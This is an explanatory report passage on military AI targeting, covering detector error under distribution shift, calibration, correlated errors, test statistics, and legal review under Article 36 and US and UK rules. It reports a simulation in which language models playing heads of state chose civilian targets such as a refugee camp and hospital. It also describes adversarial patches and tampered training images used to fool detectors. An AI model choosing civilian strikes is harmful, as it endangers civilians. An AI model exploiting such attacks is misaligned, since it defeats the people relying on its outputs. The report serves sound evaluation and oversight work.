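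All 35 detectors did worse in the United States, but in different ways. In Italy, between 91% and 93% of the marks made by the five detectors in the table were right, too narrow a range to tell them apart. In the United States, more than half of YOLOv12-S's marks were wrong, while D-FINE-XL made hardly any wrong marks but missed almost two thirds of the mines. A truck detector that failed like YOLOv12-S would put civilian drivers in danger, while one that failed like D-FINE-XL would mostly miss military targets.

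Terrain, light, camera angle and the look of the mines all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the loss in performance, and results may differ for vehicles. The original release also swapped the two mine types in the American test labels, which counted correct answers as mistakes and made the loss look much worse than it was. When the team corrected the labels and marked the same answers again, the average score of the YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original labels rose from 10.1 to 35.0 out of 100.

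RF-DETR-L is the best evidence here that newer models cope better. Its designers built it on a large network already trained on other images to recognise general visual patterns, and it kept most of its accuracy. But newer models did not always score higher. All five sizes of YOLO26, the most recent YOLO version in the comparison, scored lower on the American images than the same sizes of the older YOLOv8, and Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design, beat everything except RF-DETR-L. On the same data-centre chip, RF-DETR-L processed about 22 images a second and YOLOv12-S about 400. The maker of a small armed drone with a modest onboard computer may therefore be tempted to choose a faster detector, the kind that loses the most accuracy on images from a new place.

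In Shaya's radar tests, pre-training a model on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the change of scene, and the model reached 16.8% accuracy. With the vehicle removed from the images, it scored higher than the ordinary network on both datasets, so it was relying more on the background. Shaya tested only one such model with one training recipe. The official benchmark ranks the two networks in the opposite order in new scenes, though both score under 20%.

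The angle of view also affects accuracy. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angle at which the radar looked down at the vehicles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. In another test, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. With a 45-degree gap, the network recognised the ten missing types only 9.0% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. It recognised those 30 types 68.6% of the time, so a user could easily have thought it competent at that angle. If nobody has photographed a certain farm lorry from above, the truck detector may likewise label it as a known vehicle, possibly a military truck, instead of reporting an unknown one.

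Users can notice some shifts without understanding the model. The angle of view is always known, so Shaya suggests measuring how far it is from the nearest training images of each vehicle type and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) covers tools that compare incoming images with the training data and raise an alarm, and examines how quickly and how well they do so. Speed matters a great deal for a loitering munition, which may attack before the alarm comes. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) offers generated aerial images in different weather, on which researchers can test rules for catching a detector's mistakes during use.

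If the engineers had a readable description of the truck detector, they could work out how it would respond to snow on canvas, provided they thought of snow. They still would not know about the bakery vans, because that surprise comes from the enemy's plans, not the network.

### Deception

Camouflage and dummy vehicles can fool both people and machines, but an opponent can also mislead a learned detector with patterns that a person would ignore. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) treats the vulnerability of aerial detectors as a matter of security as well as accuracy. An opponent may also tamper with the images used to train the model. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* includes experiments with tampered radar images in which the changes were hard to see by eye.

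Deception undermines test results more thoroughly than bad weather does. The rate of one civilian vehicle in 200 came from drivers who were not trying to influence the detector, but an enemy will look for cases where it fails and create more of them. If the enemy hides trucks, the attacker misses targets, but if he puts a convincing dummy beside a row of houses, a mistaken strike on it harms the people inside them.

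A clear description of how a model works would help engineers find its weak points sooner, but it would do the same for an enemy who obtained it. Enemies can also exploit the weak points of fully understood weapons, for example by using smoke against laser guidance.

### A score of 0.9

The detector's score looks like a probability because of a formula at the end of the network. The last layer produces a raw number for each possible answer, say 4.0 for "military truck" and 1.8 for "other". The softmax formula turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

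truck score = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^1.8) ≈ 0.90

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that such scores obey the basic rules of probability, but nothing in the formula ensures that they match how often the model is right. In a calibrated model they do match, so about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers can improve the match after training by dividing the raw numbers by a constant, chosen using cases with known answers. If the constant is 2, the same vehicle gets a score of 0.75. "Military truck" is still the top label, but with a threshold of 0.8 the box disappears.

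Calibrating a detector's confidence scores on known cases often fails under distribution shift, when new data differ from those cases. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), the detector may then give high scores to wrong answers or low scores to right ones, and the error can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image.

A detector can lose its calibration, meaning its scores no longer match how often it is right, even if it reacts to each vehicle exactly as before. If the army moves most of its convoys to another road, a larger share of the vehicles that score 0.9 on the old road will be civilian than in the tests. A readable description of the network would not reveal this, because the network has not changed.

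The evidence on calibration is fairly good for newer models. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different hospital scanner. The tasks included animal photographs and medical scans but no overhead imagery. Models adapted from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both in familiar conditions and after the change. Averaging several models also helped. However, methods that improved calibration after a change often made it worse in familiar conditions, so an engineer may have to choose which conditions to favour.

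Improving a detector's confidence scores does not restore accuracy it has lost. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of car cameras in which researchers improved these scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also notes that detectors commonly keep a threshold chosen in the old conditions, with no guarantee of how many objects they will miss in the new ones. The truck detector's threshold of 0.8, even if sensible in June, may therefore be a bad choice in January.

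### The same mistake on every drone

Copies of the same detector tend to make the same mistakes. If three observers each have a one in 200 chance of mistaking a certain green timber lorry for an army truck, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in eight million. Three drones with copies of the same detector view the lorry from slightly different places, which helps a little, but if one mistakes it for an army truck, the others probably will too. An army that installs the detector on 500 drones may therefore repeat the mistake along the whole front before anyone has investigated the first case.

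Buying the second detector from another company may help less than it seems, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The best measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when their designs were different. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

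A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. Image detectors are a different technology and may share fewer mistakes, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining models made their scores more trustworthy. But detectors that learned from the same public images, or from the same pre-trained network, could well miss the same things.

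Every copy of a model would make the same mistakes even if the model were perfectly readable. Transparency would let the engineers find the timber lorry problem earlier, and they could then send one correction to all 500 drones, which is not possible with human observers.

### Updates after release

A frozen model goes out of date as the war changes, so there is good reason to update it. But two versions can have the same error rate and make different mistakes. Suppose engineers retrain the detector on pictures of timber lorries. The new version stops marking them but starts marking some refrigerated vans, and its error rate is still one in 200. Operators who had learned to double-check timber lorries are still checking those instead of the vans.

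Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious risk, which arises when a team trains a system on many kinds of landscape but tests and adjusts it in only one, such as temperate Europe. Each adjustment can fit the system more closely to that landscape, and its performance may then fall even in others it was trained on. This would be hard to detect without field tests elsewhere.

Frequent changes also make a model's behaviour hard to predict. Wood and Rebera point out that if engineers retrain a model every few weeks or months, the next version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. They also consider systems that can rewrite their own programs during operation, which may leave people unable to say with certainty afterwards what code was running. A readable description covers only one version of a system, so if the system learned continuously while deployed, engineers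 would need a new description for every change and would have to finish reading it before the next strike.

### Language models and agents

Language models, which produce text one piece at a time, are unpredictable in further ways. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An officer who asks twice for a summary of the same reports may therefore get two different summaries, only one of which mentions that a truck belongs to a hospital. Transparency would not remove this variation, because it comes from a random draw. Engineers can largely remove it by having the program always pick the most probable piece, but the answer may still depend on how the officer words the question. "Is this truck a military objective?" and "Why is this truck a military objective?" could produce different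 assessments of the same evidence.

An agent is a language model that also acts, for instance by searching databases, running programs or calling other models. Suppose an agent prepares target files in 20 steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes a file without a mistake only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Real agents sometimes correct their own errors, which raises the figure, but a wrong vehicle registration at step three can also make every later step wrong.

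*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between whether an agent can do a task and whether it does it every time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs will almost certainly succeed at least once in three attempts, but it will succeed in all three only about 73% of the time. In the paper's measurements, agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. That could matter for the target file, because an agent that looks up the hospital's vehicles after sending its recommendation has done the right check too late.

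In the same measurements, larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, and models that reason through a problem before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not. However, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, and larger models were often less consistent. An army that moved its agent to a larger model might therefore get fewer wrong target files, but the agent might also be less likely to produce the same file when given the same task again.

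## How much can testing and legal review establish before use?

The strongest case for using the truck detector despite its opacity is that people safely rely on many things they do not understand. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. Mine-clearance organisations use dogs, although nobody is quite sure which smells the dogs follow. A dog and its handler may start work only after they find the mines that testers have buried at known spots in a field.

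By this argument, it does not matter whether the detector responds to the canvas or the checkpoint, as long as it has made very few mistakes over thousands of vehicles. The rules on attacks support it, because they concern expected effects and do not mention mechanisms. Understanding a program also does not replace testing it, since an engineer who can explain every line may still be wrong about how it will perform on a muddy road. But the argument assumes that the tests were large enough, that the road resembles the test site, and that the drone still carries the software the engineers tested.

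### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers send 300 civilian vehicles past the drone and the detector marks none of them. The false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, each vehicle has a probability of 1 − p of passing unmarked, and if the trials are independent, all n vehicles pass unmarked with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

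(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Civilian vehicles tested, none marked | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | Wrong marks per 10,000 civilian vehicles at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

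If a detector wrongly marks no civilian vehicles in 300 trials, a commander may infer that its error rate is probably no higher than 1%, but not that it is near zero. A detector that would wrongly mark 30 of the next 10,000 civilian vehicles could easily have passed the same test. After 3,000 trials without an error, the commander can expect no more than about ten wrong marks in 10,000. The 95% confidence level describes how often bounds calculated this way are correct, not the probability that this particular detector's error rate is below the bound. A commander who knows that a similar detector failed elsewhere has good reason to be more doubtful.

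The same caution applies when the test does produce mistakes. If the detector wrongly marked five of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the measured error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

Independence is easy to get wrong. A drone that films one lorry for ten seconds may record 300 frames, but these amount to roughly one trial. If ten local lorries each drive past 30 times, the test has 300 passes but hardly more than ten independent vehicles, and a clean result then rules out only rates above about 26%. (The shortcut 3/n becomes inaccurate with so few trials.)

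Engineers can also spoil a test by repeating it. A detector with a true error rate of 1% has a one in 20 chance of getting through 300 vehicles without a mistake. If a company tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one will pass is almost two in three, and the company can submit that version with a perfect test report. Reviewers therefore need to know how many versions failed.

A large test may also include few of the vehicles that matter most. If only 12 of the 3,000 civilian vehicles were ambulances, and the detector marked none of them, the upper bound on the rate at which it marks ambulances is about 22%. Humanitarian law specially protects medical vehicles, so a commander who expects them on the road should ask for a separate figure for them.

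### How many of the marked vehicles are trucks?

When the army moved its convoys to another road, civilian vehicles made up a larger share of those the detector marked. If military trucks are rarer still, even a good detector can be wrong about half the vehicles it marks. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass, 100 of them military trucks, and the detector finds 95% of the trucks but also marks 1% of the civilian vehicles. It would then mark 95 trucks and 99 civilian vehicles.

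| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks marked | 95 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 99 | 495 |
| Share of marked vehicles that are military | 49% | 16% |
| Share of all 10,000 vehicles classified correctly | 99% | 95% |

A commander can infer from the 95% detection rate that about five of the 100 trucks will go unmarked, but not how likely a marked vehicle is to be a truck. The 1% false-positive rate means that a civilian driver has about a one in 100 chance of being marked, if the errors are spread evenly across all vehicles. The most useful figure for the decision to strike is the 49% of marked vehicles that are trucks. If the commander knows nothing else about a marked vehicle, it is about as likely to be civilian as military, and an order to attack every marked vehicle would hit slightly more civilian vehicles than trucks. If the false-positive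 rate were 5%, only about one marked vehicle in six would be a truck.

Overall accuracy is the best-sounding figure but the least informative one here. A detector that marked nothing would also classify 99% of the vehicles correctly, because 99% of them are civilian.

The maker's figures may come from a test set with a very different mix of vehicles. With 100 military trucks and 100 civilian vehicles, the same detector would mark 95 trucks and one civilian vehicle, so its maker could truthfully report that 99% of its marks were right. For even 95% of its marks to be right on the road, the detector could mark no more than five of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. To show that it meets this rate, testers would have to run it on about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a single false mark. Humanitarian law sets no percentage at which a commander may stop checking,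 but a commander who knows that half the marks are wrong can hardly treat a mark as verification, rather than as a reason to look more closely.

### When are conditions like those tested?

These figures hold only for conditions like those of the test. Snow or a new road can raise the error rate several times over, as has happened when detectors were run on images from new places. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones. Error-free trials on one road are evidence of reliability there, but to learn about robustness, testers have to vary the conditions, which multiplies the work. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two flying heights make 24 combinations, and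 3,000 civilian vehicles in each would mean 72,000 trials. Testers can fill some of the gaps with simulated images if they can show that the detector responds to them as it does to real ones.

Gunners know that range, wind and air temperature affect a shell, and they record these, so they can tell when their firing tables no longer apply. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions for the detector. If it relies on the checkpoint, the checkpoint's position is a test condition, but testers who don't know this won't record it. Testers therefore need some understanding of how the detector works to know which conditions to record, although the argument for the black box was that they could do without it.

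A defender could fairly reply that dog handlers have no complete list either, and that they make up for it by testing the dogs repeatedly, including on the ground where the dogs will work. An army could do the same on a supply route that it has watched for months, checking each week's marks against vehicles it has identified by other means. It could not test the detector this way on a road that its drones reach for the first time during an offensive, or against a trick the enemy has not yet tried. Testing can justify a good deal of trust in an opaque detector where conditions are stable and someone keeps checking, but much less where the army most needs the detector's help.

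### Testing a model that chooses targets

Testers can check a detector's answers by inspecting the vehicle, but there is usually no set of correct answers for a system that writes plans. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers one way to test language models as planners, which is to put them in a simulated crisis and count the targets they choose.

Drinkall tested three off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, a single model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. The countries chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, and a language model summarised the results before the next turn. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets with both civilian and military functions, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as a refugee camp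 and a hospital. Each model completed 30 runs, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

To compare the models' expected harm, Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of civilian deaths, the average from three real attacks in the past ten years. These averages range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. They don't account for factors such as the time of day or any warning given, and Drinkall uses them to compare models, not to forecast deaths.

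All three models chose civilian targets, with what Drinkall calls breach rates of 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 struck an average of 3.47 civilian targets per run and Gemini 2.5 struck 0.90. Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike averaged 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. This average rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test of a single decision might have missed the worst behaviour.

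The list named every target, so a model that chose "Refugee Camp" had not misidentified anything. A detector's error rate would not reveal this kind of failure. Another 2025 benchmark, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues, measures how often models refuse unlawful orders. Drinkall finds this useful but insufficient, because real conflicts also involve choices that are not plainly illegal.

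The experiment is weak evidence about any system that an army uses. The models played heads of state in a game rather than advising a targeting officer, and newer models have since replaced all three. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The experiment was also small. Even if a model had chosen no civilian target in its 30 runs, its true rate could still have been as high as about 10% by the rule of three, and ten runs per region are too few for firm comparisons between regions. The method is more useful than the scores, because an army could run it thousands of times on its own system, with its own instructions, before using that system.

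### Who reviews a new weapon

Legal reviewers must use test results to judge a weapon before troops use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops or buys a weapon, so a country that imports a loitering munition must reach its own conclusion rather than simply adopt the seller's. According to the ICRC's commentary, reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and need not anticipate every misuse.

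Each state reviews its own weapons. No international body checks the results, the Protocol does not require states to publish them, and only a minority of states are known to have a standing procedure. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974, and lawyers in each of its armed services conduct the reviews. In Britain, lawyers from the three services carry out reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's in-house think tank.

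Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For a small drone with an ordinary warhead, the questions about treaties and suffering are quick to answer. Whether its users can direct it at military objectives depends on the detector, and there the lawyers can only be as well informed as the engineers allow. "97% accurate" will not help them much. They need to know:

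- the intended targets, areas and weather, and the threshold at which the detector marks a vehicle;
- how many vehicles of each kind the testers used, and how many mistakes the detector made with each;
- where the training and test images came from, and whether any image is in both sets;
- which mistakes testers already know about, such as the green timber lorries;
- which version they tested, how many earlier versions failed, and what the maker plans to change after delivery.

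A company may regard its training images as a trade secret. The defence ministry can require access in the contract, but access is much harder to get after it has paid. If reviewers cannot see the images, they can still ask for independent tests on vehicles the company has never filmed, which often provide better evidence than the images would.

Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only in dry weather and on roads without hospital traffic. These conditions can protect people only if commanders receive them. A tribunal would then consider them part of the information the commander had when deciding to attack, and a launch in heavy snow would be hard to defend.

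### Does software that only recommends targets need a review?

Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system is a "weapon, means or method of warfare" under article 36. Some argue that it isn't, because it harms nobody by itself, and if everything that informs an attack counted, states would have to review maps and binoculars. Others argue that if an army chooses its targets by working through a list that the software produces, the software is part of how the army fights. The second view seems to fit the article's purpose better, because the detector makes the same false marks whether it is built into a munition or shows its results to an operator. The operator adds a check, but if nobody reviews the system, nobody has examined how good that check is.

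In September 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of equipment for shooting down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memorandum, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. A camera that marks hostile drones for a gunner could well be one of these systems.

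Others want tighter rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. If Congress or the Pentagon adopted these ideas, they would change American policy but not the meaning of article 36.

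The outcome of testing and legal review matters because armies already use AI targeting software on a large scale. According to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

### When retraining calls for a new review

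The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. This works well for hardware, since a bigger warhead plainly alters a weapon's function and a new paint colour does not. Hegseth's memorandum contains a similar rule for safety reviews. The services may not repeat a review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

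It is difficult to say which changes to a neural network are material. Retraining usually changes most of its parameters slightly, but reviewers cannot tell which vehicles the new version will mark from the number of parameters changed or from an unchanged error rate. An operator can also lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 in a moment without changing any parameters, and the false-positive rate might rise from 1% to 5%. By the arithmetic above, that would increase the number of wrongly marked vehicles from 99 to 495. A sensible rule would therefore treat a new threshold as a new configuration and judge changes by their effects rather than their size.

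Engineers can measure this by running both versions on the same set of images and listing every vehicle they classify differently. If none of 3,000 civilian vehicles changes from unmarked to marked, then by the rule of three the new version probably puts no more than about one in 1,000 such vehicles at new risk. Engineers must keep these images out of the training set, or the test won't show how the new version handles images it wasn't trained on. They may want to train on them anyway, because the images on which the old detector failed are the most useful ones for training its successor.

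A full review of every version would soon be impractical. Under the counter-drone memorandum, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If engineers retrain the detector every two weeks, a review that took the full ten days would use up most of the time before the next version. A workable compromise is for reviewers to approve a range of changes in advance. Engineers could then release any version that stays within agreed limits on the comparison test, but a new type of target, terrain or sensor would always require another legal review. A system that continues to learn during a mission has no fixed version to compare, so reviewers could approve it only if its makers can show that it will stay within set limits whatever it learns.

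### The rules in the United States

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year afterwards. RTVI, citing the Washington Post, reports that no new version had appeared by the end of September.

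DoD Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, and further testing if the system changes after initial operational testing. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats described this wording in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in Just Security. An extract in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, shows that the directive also requires clear feedback on the system's status and controls that trained operators can readily understand (*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). Operators must be able to tell what the machine is about to do and how to switch it off. The passage on controls does not require that anyone be able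 to explain why the model marked a truck as a target.

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive these approvals but not the legal review. A section of the 2026 defence act covers notification of waivers and, according to a summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

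A semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, does not need the senior approvals. The directive's examples of such groups include a particular formation of enemy tanks, and Just Security doubts that a class as broad as "any armoured vehicle" would qualify. On that reading, a loitering munition that may attack any military truck on the road would be autonomous and need the approvals. The Pentagon has not said how narrow a group must be.

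Opinions differ on how strict the directive is. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the revision added a flowchart and a working group without imposing major new limits on developers. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by because, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how the planned changes might endanger American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire from targeting recommendation systems as well as from weapons.

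KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after delivery. Without such monitoring, an army has no way to learn that a detector is facing conditions unlike those in its tests. The division that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered few of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

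Other recent changes aim at speed. NSPM-11 gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and plans a dedicated test range. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without official knowledge and approval, which could stop a supplier from retraining the detector unannounced. Under Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme for autonomous systems, the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides the realistic conditions that a test range lacks, but nobody may ever visit the wreck. An army that counts every destroyed vehicle as a success could then buy more of a detector that mistakes timber lorries for military trucks. The counter-drone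 rules may also change again. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a new version in November.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so article 36 binds it. Its lawyers review weapons at several stages of procurement, but the Ministry of Defence does not publish the results. The ministry set out its principles for AI in its June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and turned them into instructions for staff and suppliers in November 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The instructions cover a system from design to retirement, and projects with more serious ethical risks need approval from more senior people.

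The British principles come closer than the American directive to answering the case for black-box systems. They require people who work with an AI system to understand it well enough for their role, which may include knowing where not to use it and how it fails. However, the ministry accepts that some learning systems are hard to explain fully, and asks instead that people can audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable. A thoroughly tested detector could meet that requirement even if nobody knew what the network had learned. The ministry also expects its staff to keep testing for reliability, particularly when systems learn or move to a new setting.

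Neither government has published a maximum false-positive rate or a minimum number of trials for a system that identifies targets. Reviewers in both countries therefore decide for each weapon whether 300 error-free trials are enough or 3,000 are needed.

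## Can explanation methods show why a model marked a target?

Explanation methods can often show which parts of a picture go with a high score, but engineers cannot yet rely on any of them for the reason behind a particular mark, unless the model is simple enough to read. Suppose the approved truck detector gives a lorry a score of 0.9, the lorry turns out to be carrying timber, and the engineers want to know what in the picture produced the score. An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output, but it can be plausible without being faithful. If a tool highlights the lorry's canvas cover, an officer will probably accept this because a person would look at the cover too, but the officer's agreement is not evidence that the detector used it.

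Even a faithful explanation covers only one output. If it shows that a canvas cover raised one lorry's score, engineers still don't know how the detector will score the next lorry, or the same one under snow. To forecast that, they need a rule that holds for many vehicles, and they have to check it on vehicles they did not use to find it. Slides for the explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, listed explaining individual decisions and conveying how the system will behave in the future as separate aims. Before a launch, the forecast matters more, whether or not the law also requires a reason for each mark.

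### Models simple enough to read

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation. If the engineers had each vehicle's measurements in a table, they could train a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. It might mark any vehicle that is over seven metres long, has three axles and is driving close behind two similar ones. Anyone could trace why it marked a particular lorry and work out whether it would mark the next one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with tools that explain an opaque model after training. These tools only approximate the model and may misstate how it reached an output.

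A decision tree is its own explanation, so there is no need to test whether the explanation is faithful to the model. But a tree with 5,000 branches is too large for a person to follow in practice. Reading a tree also does not show whether its rule is right or where its measurements came from. If a neural network estimated a vehicle's length and counted its axles, that earlier step is still opaque.

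People can catch a bad rule in a readable model before anyone acts on it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them, a readable set of rules, included the rule that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. An opaque model trained on the same records could have learned the same thing without anyone noticing.

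Armies use neural networks to recognise vehicles on the assumption that opaque models are more accurate. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), an Indian think tank's brief on military uses of AI, describes more explainable systems as low-performing by default because they process information so simply. DARPA started its explainable AI programme from a similar assumption. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Turek, includes a chart in which the most accurate techniques are the least explainable. The chart is labelled "notional", so it illustrates the assumption rather than measured results.

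Others reply that many tasks involve no trade-off between accuracy and readability. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), Rudin and colleagues argued in 2022 that readable models can match or even beat opaque ones in many high-stakes applications. There is some evidence for this. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison of one family of readable models that found strong evidence against the trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ones, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off.

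Much of this evidence comes from tables, in which each column already means something, such as a patient's age. A photograph is a million brightness values, none of which means anything alone, and even *Transparent AI* expects a larger accuracy gap for such data and for subtle patterns. The trade-off between accuracy and readability is therefore probably real for recognising trucks in drone video. It may not be real later in the attack, when the task is to estimate how many people are near the road. That estimate might depend on the hour, the day of the week and the distance to the nearest houses, which fit in a table. Before buying an opaque model for that job, an army should see it beat a readable one. It is unclear which readable model to try, since Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Methods that produce very compact models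 also took much longer to train.

### Heat maps and attribution scores

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the output. One popular method, Grad-CAM, uses the last layer of the network that still has the layout of the picture. That layer consists of many small grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where a certain pattern occurs. In a common type of network, each pattern has a weight that fixes how much it counts towards "military truck", and the heat at a point is

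heat = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

with any negative result set to zero. LIME, another method, treats the network as a sealed box. The program hides random patches of the picture, perhaps 1,000 times, records the score each time, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the network for pictures close to this one. SHAP works out the contribution of each pixel by comparing the picture with a set of background pictures.

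The weighted sum in LIME is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) warns that surrogates are only approximations and cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding". Engineers can test how good the approximation is by blanking out the part of the picture that the heat map marks as most important. The model's score should fall further than when they blank out a random part. They can also scramble the network's weights, which should make the map look quite different. If the map barely changes, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

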